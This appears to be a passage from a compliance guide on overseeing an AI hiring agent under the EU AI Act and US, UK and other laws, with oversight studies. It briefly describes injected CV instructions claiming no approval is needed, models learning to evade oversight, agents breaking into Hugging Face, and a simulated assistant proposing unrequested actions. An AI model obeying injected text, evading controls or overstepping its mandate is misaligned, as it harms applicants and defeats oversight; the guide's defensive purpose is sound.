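The work starts with risk management under Article 9, which requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must repeat this throughout the system's life. The seller's list would include an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, a ranking that puts people over 50 lower, and a verification service that gives a wrong answer. To deal with wrong answers, the seller could require a recruiter to see any outside answer before the agent lowers someone's rank because of it. The seller could then run 100 test applications with false verification answers and record how many ranks fell anyway.

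The results go into the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the provider to write this before the system goes on the market, keep it up to date, and make it clear enough for an authority to assess compliance. The minimum contents are in the European Commission's *Annex IV*. For the recruitment agent, they might look like this:

| Required content | What the seller could write |
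|---|---|
| Purpose, version and connections | Ranks applicants and books interviews; version 4.2; connects to the applicant database, calendar, email and degree verification agent |
| Development | Which model the seller licensed and how it adapted it |
| What the system optimises for | Match with the job requirements, and why the seller chose this |
| Planned changes | Which tools or model versions may change, and the tests each change must pass |
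| Testing | Methods, data and results, including possible discrimination, in signed and dated reports |
| Limits | Accuracy for particular groups, and foreseeable errors |
| Controls | Human oversight and cyber security measures |
| Standards | Those applied, or a detailed description of the solutions used instead |
| Monitoring after sale | What the seller collects from customers and how it responds |

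The entry on what the system optimises for is short but deserves careful thought. An agent built to predict whom the employer would have hired in the past may repeat the employer's past preferences, including unlawful ones. An authority could spot that problem from one sentence in the file, without examining any rankings.

Small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps may use a simplified form, which the Commission must provide. They have less to write, but their agents must meet the same requirements.

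#### Testing for discrimination with sensitive data

A seller cannot easily test whether the agent treats ethnic groups differently without knowing the ethnicity of the people in the test. The amendment added Article 4a, which lets providers of high-risk systems use data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. Deployers may do the same for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination or other serious harm. They can already use this provision to prepare for the high-risk duties.

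The conditions bar anyone from passing the sensitive data to another party, so the Dublin company cannot rely on Article 4a to send its applicants' ethnicity data to the seller. It would have to run the test itself and send back results that do not identify anyone. The tester must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends. The method and the results can stay in the file.

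#### Instructions for the employer

The Dublin company receives the instructions for use, but not the full technical documentation. Under Article 13, the instructions must explain what the agent is for, how accurate it is, where it may fail, how people should oversee it and how to collect its logs. For example, the seller could explain that the agent often misreads career breaks and tell recruiters to check every application that contains one. This would help recruiters more than a sentence such as "review results carefully".

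The instructions also matter if something goes wrong, because the employer must follow them when using the agent. If they forbid bulk rejections and a recruiter sends 52 at once, the employer has probably breached that duty. But if the software has a large "reject all" button, the seller will have trouble explaining why it built a feature for something its instructions forbid.

### Checking the agent and signing for it

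Before selling the agent, the seller must carry out a conformity assessment to establish that it meets the high-risk requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of recruitment systems do this themselves, without an outside assessment body. They follow the internal control procedure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*. The seller checks its quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation.

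It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, a short document in which it takes responsibility for the agent's compliance. It also adds the CE mark, in digital form for software, and registers the product.

Internal control is quicker and cheaper than an outside assessment, but it may mean that nobody independent reads the file until something has gone wrong. A seller would benefit from having the assessment checked by someone who did not build the agent and whose pay does not depend on the release date. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to recruitment through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation.

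The seller must keep the file for ten years after the system goes on the market. activemind.legal's *Article 18* lists the technical documentation, the quality management documents, the declaration, and any decisions by outside assessment bodies. The seller must keep logs for at least six months, so an authority could learn in 2037 how the seller tested version 4.2 but have no record of what the agent did in 2028. The seller should store the test inputs and results with the file, because a report that contains only the word "passed" will be of little use by then.

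### Working without the standards

Following a harmonised standard gives a provider a presumption of conformity, but an authority can still prove that the agent falls short. The standards are voluntary, though a provider that does not use them must describe its own solutions in detail under Annex IV.

The only standard available so far is on quality management and covers how the seller organises its work. Meeting it does not show that the rankings are accurate or that the mailbox is secure. Nannini and colleagues list further drafts on risk management, data quality, bias, accuracy and cyber security, which the European standards bodies aimed to complete by the end of 2026.

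The delay in standards matters less for recruitment systems than for facial recognition, because the seller of a recruitment system uses internal control with or without them. A provider of facial recognition must go to an outside assessment body if no harmonised standards or equivalent Commission specifications exist.

The recruitment seller mainly loses certainty. It has to choose its own measure of accuracy and explain why that measure is suitable. For example, it could count how many of the agent's top ten candidates would also have been chosen by experienced recruiters. If it waits until autumn 2027 for a standard, it may have only weeks to collect the evidence. It makes more sense to start from the Act's text, use the drafts as a guide, and link each requirement to its evidence in a table where references to standards can be added later.

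The amended AI Act treats a product that meets the cyber security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on connected products, as also meeting its own. But Nannini and colleagues note that an agent sold purely as an online service may fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. That Act's main technical standards are also not due until 30 October 2027, about six weeks before it fully applies.

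### Impact assessments in Dublin

The GDPR already requires organisations to write a data protection impact assessment before they use personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. An agent that ranks job applicants almost certainly meets that test, so the Dublin employer must also write one. It must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary, and assess the risks and the measures taken against them. The Irish data protection authority can demand the assessment, and can fine the company up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover if it fails to produce one.

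The AI Act also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, but many private employers will never have to do one. The European Commission's *Article 27* limits the duty to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. The Dublin company is an ordinary private employer, so it is exempt.

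The article probably does cover a private hospital that buys the same agent, even if the hospital uses it only to hire nurses. The European Commission's *Recital 96* names education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as areas where private organisations may provide public services. The article refers to the kind of organisation and does not require the AI itself to provide the service.

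The hospital would describe how it will use the agent, how often and for how long, which groups this affects, what could harm them, who oversees the agent, and how people can complain. It must finish the assessment before first using the agent and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Since the amendment, it can refer to sections of its data protection assessment or copy them in. The AI Office must provide a template.

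Article 27 is not on the list of duties that carry the €15 million fine, but the assessment it requires is still mandatory, because each member state must set penalties for any breach of the Act. The amount may vary by country.

### When a change requires a new assessment

An agent needs a new conformity assessment if it is substantially modified after the seller signs the declaration, even if the same customer continues to use it. A substantial modification is an unforeseen change that affects the agent's compliance or intended purpose.

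Nannini and colleagues do not regard every adaptation as a modification. An agent that chooses between tested tools, or looks up documents during a task, is doing what the provider assessed. Retraining the model on customers' data is more likely to count. Applied to the recruitment agent, their approach gives roughly these results:

| Change | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| The agent chooses another tool from the tested list | No |
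| The seller adds a tool that scores video interviews | Yes, unless it planned and tested the addition |
| The agent finds an unknown verification service and relies on it | Probably, if this affects accuracy or security |
| The agent remembers recruiters' choices and uses them in later rankings | Depends on whether the seller set limits and tested the effect |
| The seller replaces the language model | Yes, unless the replacement stays within a planned change |
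| The seller retrains the model on past hiring decisions | Probably, unless it planned and tested this |

The seller could therefore state in the original file that it will replace the model at most twice a year, run the same 10,000 test applications through both versions, and release the new one only if accuracy and each group's shortlisting rate stay within fixed limits. The Act's express rule on pre-determined changes concerns systems that continue to learn. But the general definition of substantial modification excludes changes planned in the assessment, so the same method should work for a new model. A clause reserving the right to change the model at any time would be too vague, because Annex IV requires a detailed description.

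The agent's memory is harder to plan for. Suppose a Dublin recruiter rejects several candidates with long career breaks, and the agent stores this as a preference. It may then start to rank parents lower, even though its software, tools and model haven't changed. The simplest precaution is to clear the memory after each vacancy. A seller that wants the agent to remember more should save dated copies of the memory so that an investigator can find out when the ranking changed.

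### Can a drifting agent comply at all?

Nannini and colleagues go further, arguing that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot meet the Act's requirements on logging, oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring after sale, because the provider cannot show that the agent is still the system it assessed. They present this as the current legal position in their summary for providers.

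The paper dates from April 2026, before the amendment postponed the high-risk duties, so its timing is out of date. Its argument would still apply from December 2027.

EU product law was not written with drift in mind, which strengthens their case. The Commission's Blue Guide, its non-binding handbook on product rules, treats a software change as substantial if it alters the product's functions or performance in an unforeseen way, it creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and someone supplies the modified product. An agent that gradually learns to mark applicants down for career breaks may meet the first two conditions, but there is no update to examine and nobody has supplied a modified product.

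The best reply to the claim that drift is "untraceable" is that the seller can trace most of its causes. The seller decides which tools the agent can reach, which model it uses and what it may remember, and it can trace most drift if it fixes these and records every change. It can also test for drift without knowing the cause, by giving the agent the same applications every month and comparing the rankings. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and an acceptable level of remaining risk, not perfectly stable behaviour.

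Such tests have to be large. Suppose the agent shortlists about 20% of applicants, and the seller compares 200 test applicants over 50 with 200 younger ones. Even if the agent treats both groups alike, chance can easily produce a gap of eight percentage points. With 5,000 in each group, that gap shrinks to about 1.6 points. Running 10,000 invented applications costs little, so the seller has no good reason to choose the smaller test.

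A fixed test can still miss problems that arise only with real recruiters, stored memories or other companies' agents. Nannini and colleagues cite a study of multi-agent systems that found drift measurable but too irregular for current monitoring to catch reliably, and they find that no published evaluation method is good enough yet for such systems. Their conclusion is convincing for an agent that finds its own tools and keeps an unlimited memory, but it does not rule out a recruitment agent with a fixed tool list, a memory that the seller can inspect and a large monthly test. They seem to accept this, since they recommend saved versions, continuous monitoring and automatic alerts as a minimum for compliance.

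Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin are exempt from them. If such an agent's behaviour drifts without anyone changing its design, it may remain exempt, even though a newer agent with the same problem would break the law.

### Documents for US federal agencies

No general US federal law requires a private employer to prepare a file like the EU's, but Memorandum M-25-21 applies if a federal agency buys the recruitment agent. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, and screening people for federal jobs is presumed to be high-impact.

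The agency must test the agent and complete an impact assessment before using it. The assessment covers the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the possible effects, the costs and the plan for reassessment. Someone independent of the project reviews the assessment, and an official accepts the remaining risk. The memorandum sets no fine, but an agency that cannot meet the minimum practices must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The seller has no direct duty under the memorandum, but the agency needs the seller's test results and can demand them in the contract.

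The agency also has to give the agent a security authorisation. It selects controls from NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue that is mandatory for most federal systems and voluntary for companies. The controls include restricting each account to the access it needs and protecting logs from alteration. The agency describes the controls in a security plan, has an assessor test them, and lists any weaknesses still to fix. A senior official then decides whether to accept the risk and let the system run.

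NIST did not write SP 800-53 for agents. It is preparing overlays, which select and adapt controls for a particular kind of system. The project, originally called COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems), became COSIS in October 2026 after the order on "super intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes one overlay for single agents and another for systems of several agents. Its only draft text is a January 2026 outline for predictive AI. An agency that buys an agent today therefore has to adapt the general controls itself.

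### State and city assessments

#### Colorado

Colorado's new AI law does not require companies to prepare impact assessments, although many guides still tell them to. The 2024 statute that would have required them, SB 24-205, never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and the main duties apply to decisions from 1 January 2027. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the new law drops the annual impact assessment, the risk management programme and the duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

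The law's start date has not changed, but a federal court has temporarily barred the attorney general from starting to enforce it, at the joint request of the parties to a lawsuit. The detailed rules were also unfinished in late October.

Under Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, the seller would have to document the agent's intended uses, categories of training data, known limitations and instructions for human review. Employers must keep records for at least three years after a decision. National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $20,000 per violation and notes that only the attorney general can enforce the law.

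Colorado's AI law may apply to an employer with no office in the state. It covers applicants who live there, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* (2026), so it could apply when someone in Denver seeks a remote job with the California office. The law exempts tools that only draft or route information for human review, but it can cover tools that rank applicants.

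#### California and New York City

California does require a kind of impact assessment. Under privacy regulations in force since 1 January 2026, businesses large enough to be covered by the state's consumer privacy law must assess the risks of certain uses of personal data, including automated hiring decisions. They have until 31 December 2027 to assess uses that began before 2026, and must assess newer uses before starting them. The state's privacy agency can require a business to submit the full report within 30 days. The California office would need to check whether its recruiters have a real say in the outcome, because the rule on automated decisions applies when technology fully or largely replaces human judgement.

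New York City requires a bias audit instead. An employer may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has examined them within the past year, and it must publish a summary. The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

Suppose the employer opened a New York office and the agent shortlisted 50 of 200 men and 36 of 200 women. The selection rates would be 25% and 18%, giving women an impact ratio of 0.72. Under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The city sets no pass mark, so the employer could publish the 0.72 and keep using the agent, but rejected applicants could use the figure in a discrimination claim. The audit does not cover age, so it would not show whether the agent ranked people over 50 lower.

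### How voluntary advice can become a test of care

The joint guidance requires no report, registration or certificate, and no authority collects documents under it. A claimant could still cite it as a standard of care, though no well-known case has yet been decided on that basis.

Colorado's abandoned statute shows how a legislature can give voluntary advice legal force. It offered a defence to companies that followed a recognised framework, such as NIST's for AI risks, and also found and fixed their violations. The replacement removed that defence. Jones Walker still advises companies to keep the testing programmes they built for it, as good governance.

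The programmer Simon Willison warned that an agent becomes dangerous when it reads untrusted text, has access to private data and can communicate externally. Meta turned this warning into a design rule in October 2025. Nannini and colleagues report that by February 2026 the Spanish data protection authority had adopted a version in its guidance on how the GDPR applies to agents. The recruitment agent has all three features, since it reads strangers' CVs, opens the applicant database and sends email.

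Customers can make advice binding by contract, as federal agencies do with NIST's controls. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to include security terms in their contracts with technology suppliers. A bank that bought the recruitment agent could add the joint guidance to those terms, and the seller would then have to follow it.

Nannini and colleagues cite research showing that traditional insurers are broadly excluding AI, while specialist insurers cover only narrow risks. An employer should therefore check whether its policy covers the agent. An insurer willing to cover it might well ask for access limits and tests like those in the joint guidance.

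### Which documents can be reused

| Document | Who can demand it | Use elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | EU market surveillance authorities | Facts and tests suit most other assessments |
| Instructions for use | EU authorities; the employer receives them | Much of the text suits Colorado and federal buyers |
| EU declaration of conformity | EU market surveillance authorities | None outside the EU system |
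| Data protection impact assessment | Irish data protection authority | Largely reusable in London; a good start for California and for a fundamental rights assessment |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | EU market surveillance authorities, which receive the results | Analysis may help a federal buyer |
| Federal impact assessment | The agency's own oversight bodies and the White House budget office | Analysis reusable; the official's decision is not |
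| Security authorisation | The federal agency | Control tests can support the EU file; another agency must make its own decision |
| California risk assessment | State privacy agency | Risk analysis reusable in Dublin and London |
| New York City bias audit | Anyone can read the summary | Figures reusable; other test reports do not replace the independent audit |
| Records for the joint guidance | Nobody, unless a contract requires them | Security evidence useful everywhere |

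The seller can save work by keeping one set of facts for all jurisdictions, including the system description, tool list, risk register and test results, and writing separate conclusions for each. The conclusions need to be separate because a risk that is acceptable under one law may be unlawful under another, and a signature given in Dublin has no effect in California.

The facts should be the same in every document, because the documents may be used in the same court case. A rejected applicant who sues in California can ask for the seller's EU risk file during discovery, the stage when each side must hand over relevant evidence. The file is strong evidence for the applicant if it shows that the seller knew the agent ranked older people lower and sold it unchanged, but it helps the defence if it shows that the seller found the problem, corrected it and tested again.

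## Putting people in a position to intervene

The seller's instructions may require a recruiter to approve every rejection, and the log may record that one did. That approval did not protect the engineering candidate, whose rejection was one of 52 that recruiter R-17 approved in nine seconds. To catch and correct the mistake, R-17 would have needed time to read the application, some sign that the low ranking depended on an outside company's answer, and the authority to overrule the ranking.

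Under the AI Act, the seller must build an agent that people can oversee, and the employer must appoint suitable people to oversee it. Separate laws on automated decisions, most of them already in force, determine when a person must be involved in a rejection.

### What the seller has to build

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The oversight must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Providers can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The 2026 amendment postponed the article but did not change its text.

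The article lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate:

| Overseers must be able to | What the seller could provide |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | A short list of known weaknesses, and an alert when a tool fails |
| Remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output | Training with deliberate mistakes |
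| Interpret the output correctly | The sources behind each ranking, with outside answers marked |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A button that restores a candidate's earlier place |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A stop control that also holds unsent emails |

Over-reliance, which the Act also calls automation bias, is the hardest of these to design against, because the recruiter has to keep doubting an agent that is usually right. A warning on the screen might satisfy the Act's wording without changing anyone's behaviour. In a second non-binding guide, on human oversight, AESIA (2025) suggests a "forced error" mode that produces deliberate mistakes, so the employer can count how many its recruiters notice. AESIA would allow this only in a test environment, because a planted mistake in live use could reach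 a real applicant.

As with the tests for discrimination, small samples can mislead. If a recruiter catches 8 out of 20 planted mistakes, the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 64%. If the recruiter catches 40 out of 100, the range narrows to about 30% to 50%.

AESIA recommends counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result, to help people interpret the output. For the engineering candidate, the screen could have shown "would rank eighth if the degree were confirmed", and R-17 would have known what to check. The seller should produce that sentence by running the ranking again without the verification agent's answer, not by asking the language model to explain the result.

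The stop control should also account for unfinished tasks. If the agent halts halfway through a booking, a candidate may hold an invitation for a time that the interviewer's calendar still shows as free. Disabling the agent's credential would cut off its access but leave that booking half finished. A safe halt would complete or cancel the current booking, hold all unsent emails and show the recruiter what remains open. AESIA also advises preparing a continuity plan so that recruitment can carry on without the agent. Staff may hesitate to stop the agent if there is no such plan.

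#### Two people for remote biometric identification

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

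The rule does not cover a tool that only confirms that a candidate in a video interview matches their own passport photo. It would also work poorly for routine rejections, since a second recruiter would double the work and might make the same mistake if both trust the ranking. Its requirement that two people check separately is still useful for difficult cases, because a second reviewer who can see the first one's answer is more likely to agree with it.

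### Whom the employer has to appoint

Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces Article 26(2) as amended. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support.

In Dublin, competence would mean knowing the job well enough to judge an application without the agent. Training would include practice on the agent's typical mistakes. A recruiter has authority if they can overrule a ranking without asking a manager, and support if they have enough time in the working week for the task. An employer that rates recruiters by how many applications they close each day will probably undermine both authority and support, even if both are written into the job description.

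*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act demands too little of deployers, because providers must design and explain oversight measures but nothing clearly obliges deployers to carry them out. Article 26 otherwise requires deployers only to monitor the system and to suspend its use when serious risks appear.

This criticism probably understates the duty. Article 26(1) requires deployers to take measures to ensure that they follow the instructions for use. Article 26(3) leaves them free to organise their own resources, but it refers to implementing the oversight measures the provider has indicated. AESIA's guide also expects deployers to implement those measures. But the criticism is fair when the instructions are vague. The Dublin company can follow an instruction such as "A recruiter must open each application before rejecting it", but "ensure appropriate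 oversight" leaves it to decide what is enough.

### When an agent has to wait

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve an action in advance, but the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advises organisations to prevent agents from carrying out high-impact actions without such approval. It also advises adding checkpoints wherever a mistake would have serious consequences. Its examples are resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. It suggests classifying each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and how easily someone could reverse it.

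A booking made by the recruitment agent has little impact and is easy to change. A ranking can have a large effect but is reversible until someone acts on it. A rejection email has a large effect and is hard to take back, so the agent should wait for a person before sending one.

The six agencies also want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is necessary. An agent that has misunderstood its task may also misjudge the risk, and an applicant could hide a sentence in a CV stating that no approval is needed. For the same reason, Nannini and colleagues argue that oversight must be an external constraint, not an instruction to the model. They warn that models may have learned to evade oversight from their training data, or from training that rewarded evasion. In the example, the software in front of the mail server would block any rejection email without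 a recruiter's recorded approval, whatever the agent had concluded. The joint guidance recommends regularly testing whether an agent can get around such controls.

Memorandum M-25-21 is binding on US federal agencies. For high-impact AI, it requires suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability, adequate training for operators and, where practicable, a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place. People affected by a decision must also have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, which goes beyond Article 14. A federal agency that used the recruitment agent would therefore need people to review complaints as well as the agent's proposals. Private employers in the US have no general federal duty of this kind.

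### When a rejection needs a person behind it

The AI Act's oversight rules concern the AI system. Even if an agent has an effective stop button, its rejection of an applicant can fall under laws on automated decisions, which concern the individual.

| Place | Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | No significant decision by automated means alone, with three exceptions | Since 25 May 2018 |
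| UK | UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The same | Safeguards for significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Since 5 February 2026 |
| California | Privacy regulations on automated decisions | Businesses under the state's consumer privacy law | Notice, access to information and, in some cases, an opt-out | Compliance due by 1 January 2027 |
| Australia | Privacy Act, as amended in 2024 | Organisations under the Act | A description of automated decisions in the privacy policy | From 10 December 2026 |
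| Canada | Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal bodies | A human final decision at the two highest impact levels | Since 2019, revised in 2025 |
| New Zealand | Algorithm Charter | Government agencies that sign it (voluntary) | Human oversight and a way to challenge decisions | Since July 2020 |

#### Dublin

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an employer relies on contract or consent, the applicant can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

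None of the exceptions fits the Dublin company well. European data protection authorities have accepted that automated shortlisting may be necessary when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for a post, but the Dublin office receives 500 a month. Consent is doubtful because applicants may fear they won't get the job if they refuse.

The company therefore needs a person involved in the decision. The authorities' guidelines require this reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, the agent's ranking could be an automated decision if recruiters nearly always follow it, even though a recruiter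 presses "send".

#### London

UK law applies a similar test but is more permissive. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. A ranking is profiling, so the London company cannot assume that a recruiter's click counts as meaningful involvement.

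If there is no meaningful human involvement, the company may still make the decision lawfully, but it must tell applicants about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. CVs often contain such data, for instance when an applicant mentions an illness to explain a career break, so the company would have to keep it out of the ranking.

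#### California, Sydney and elsewhere

California's privacy regulations have the most practical definition of human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the technology's output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. If the California recruiters meet all three conditions, the rules on automated decisions do not apply to the agent. Otherwise, the office must give notice before using the agent and explain its use on request. It must also offer an opt-out unless an exception applies, such as the one for certain hiring tools that work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate.

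Australia's new duty concerns only transparency and gives applicants no right to human review. The Sydney company's privacy policy must describe the kinds of personal information its software uses and the kinds of significant decisions the software makes. The duty also covers software that does something substantially and directly related to a decision, so it would apply to the ranking even if a recruiter read every application.

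If a Canadian federal department used the agent for decisions covered by Canada's directive, it would score the system in an impact assessment with four levels. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two. New Zealand has no general right to human review of automated decisions, but its Privacy Act 2020 still applies to the personal data an agent uses, including the requirement to take reasonable steps to check that the data is accurate before using it.

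### Choosing where people step in

An organisation can ask people to approve each action, approve a plan, watch the agent while it works or review the results afterwards. It can combine these arrangements, and the right one may differ between a booking and a rejection.

#### Approval before each action

AESIA usually recommends prior approval for high-risk uses, even when there are many actions to approve. In its example, a system proposes aid for families, and an official checks each amount before anyone receives a decision. Of these arrangements, only prior approval reliably gives a person the chance to stop a mistaken proposal before it leads to an email that can't be recalled.

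Approving every step requires too many approvals. The recruitment agent takes about 24,000 steps a month, and approving them all at eight seconds each would take 53 hours, more than half the time recruiters would need to read all 2,000 applications themselves. NIST warns that the resulting consent fatigue undermines the accountability that approvals are meant to provide. It also notes that an agent's requests for input can be used to obtain passwords, so an approval screen should never have a password field.

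The Spanish data protection authority's "rule of 2", adapted from Meta's design rule, helps to decide which actions need human oversight. As Nannini and colleagues summarise it, an agent without that oversight may do at most two of three things: read untrusted input, access sensitive data and take autonomous action affecting individuals.

The recruitment agent does all three, and having a recruiter approve each rejection removes the autonomous action. For bookings, the seller could instead remove the untrusted input by giving the booking tool only a candidate number and letting candidates pick from fixed times on a web page. The tool would then never read free text from a stranger and could send invitations without approval. The rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't help judge whether the person approving an action is paying attention.

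#### Approval of a plan

A recruiter can approve a whole task in advance, for example "invite these five candidates to interviews next week, using the standard email". The agent carries it out and has to ask again before doing anything else. NIST mentions such pre-approved "flight plans" as a way to reduce consent fatigue. Because the recruiter makes one decision instead of dozens, they can spend a few minutes on it.

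Approving a plan in advance works only if the agent's steps are predictable. A recruiter who approves the plan "Reject everyone below place 12", for example, does not yet know who will be below place 12 or why. Software outside the model also has to compare each action with the plan, because an agent that has misunderstood the plan will probably not detect that it is deviating from it.

#### Live monitoring with a stop control

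Monitoring does not interrupt the agent, and it can reveal problems that no single request would show, such as a sudden run of failed calendar calls. On 24 July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to consider live monitoring, alerts for unusual behaviour and ways to halt an agent.

But people cannot keep up with an agent by watching it. If the agent processed Dublin's 500 monthly applications in an hour, it would take 6,000 steps, or 100 a minute. The overseer has to rely on automated alerts, which catch only what somebody thought to look for. The software could also pause the agent automatically when an alert goes off, because the agent may take another few dozen steps before a person has read the alert.

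#### Review afterwards

Later review takes few resources and does not slow the agent down. It is also the best way to find patterns. A recruiter who sees one application at a time is unlikely to notice that the agent ranks people over 50 slightly lower, but a monthly comparison might reveal it.

It comes too late for an applicant who has already received a rejection. AESIA does not particularly recommend it for high-risk uses, and Nannini and colleagues consider it insufficient for irreversible actions that leave an unacceptable risk. The employer can lessen the problem by holding every rejection for 48 hours, which gives recruiters time to correct a ranking. Applicants then wait two days longer, with almost no burden on the employer.

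The Dublin office could sensibly require approval before each rejection, set fixed limits for bookings, have the agent pause automatically when something unusual happens, and check the rankings for discrimination every month.

### How well people catch mistakes

All these arrangements depend on people noticing when something is wrong, but experiments suggest that they often do not, even when they have the power to intervene.

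The study closest to the recruitment example comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some used a system designed to be fair and others a discriminatory one. The researchers report that the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. Their disagreement with the rest of the advice therefore did not filter out the discrimination.

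The fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions, but not bias by nationality. The seller therefore has reason to correct the ranking before relying on recruiters to do so. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy innovation team, concluded from the study that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. *BiasLab* (2026) cites another experiment in which people chose the candidates favoured by a racially biased AI up to 90% of the time, although without AI they selected from the groups at equal rates.

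Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied the approval of agents' actions. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant for one day of email, travel and shopping. It proposed 18 actions, of which 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Each participant worked with one of three arrangements:

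| Arrangement | Participants | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant approves every action | 34 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest to the participant | 44 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The participant sets standing rules in advance | 35 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

Participants who had to review every action spent about eight seconds on each and let 40% of the unrequested ones through. In the second group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Referring the right cases to people therefore solves only part of the problem.

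The standing rules resemble a plan approved in advance, but they worked poorly because participants left most decisions for later. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They therefore had to make most decisions one at a time, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. People in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

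The simulation probably overstates how careless people are, since no real money or messages were at stake. Some participants may also have welcomed actions they hadn't requested. In the group asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would consider helpful, while only 21% let it announce their trip publicly. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the standing rules, so the comparison was not fully random. Even so, the experiment shows that a recorded approval is weak evidence of what the person wanted.

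Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew the programming language Python to complete six tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 usable cases, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the faulty solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

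Success was much more closely related to time spent than to confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of that difference will be the time it took to make the repair, so requiring a minimum reading time would not necessarily produce the same gain. Beginners also resolved fewer defects than advanced programmers (17% compared with 57%), though each group had only six or seven people.

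A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with an obvious error, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that one training day with deliberate mistakes may not keep recruiters alert for a year, and that short, frequent exercises would be better.

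### 1,600 rejections: 80 hours or 4.4 hours

If the agent proposes to reject 1,600 of the four offices' 2,000 monthly applicants, reviewing the rejections takes 80 hours a month at three minutes each, or about 4.4 hours at ten seconds each.

Reading all 2,000 applications would take 100 hours, so a three-minute review of every rejection saves the employer at most 20 hours, and less if recruiters also read the applications of the 400 people they might interview. If each review takes ten seconds, the saving can reach 96 hours. Almost all of that saving comes from not reading the applications, which is what the laws on automated decisions address.

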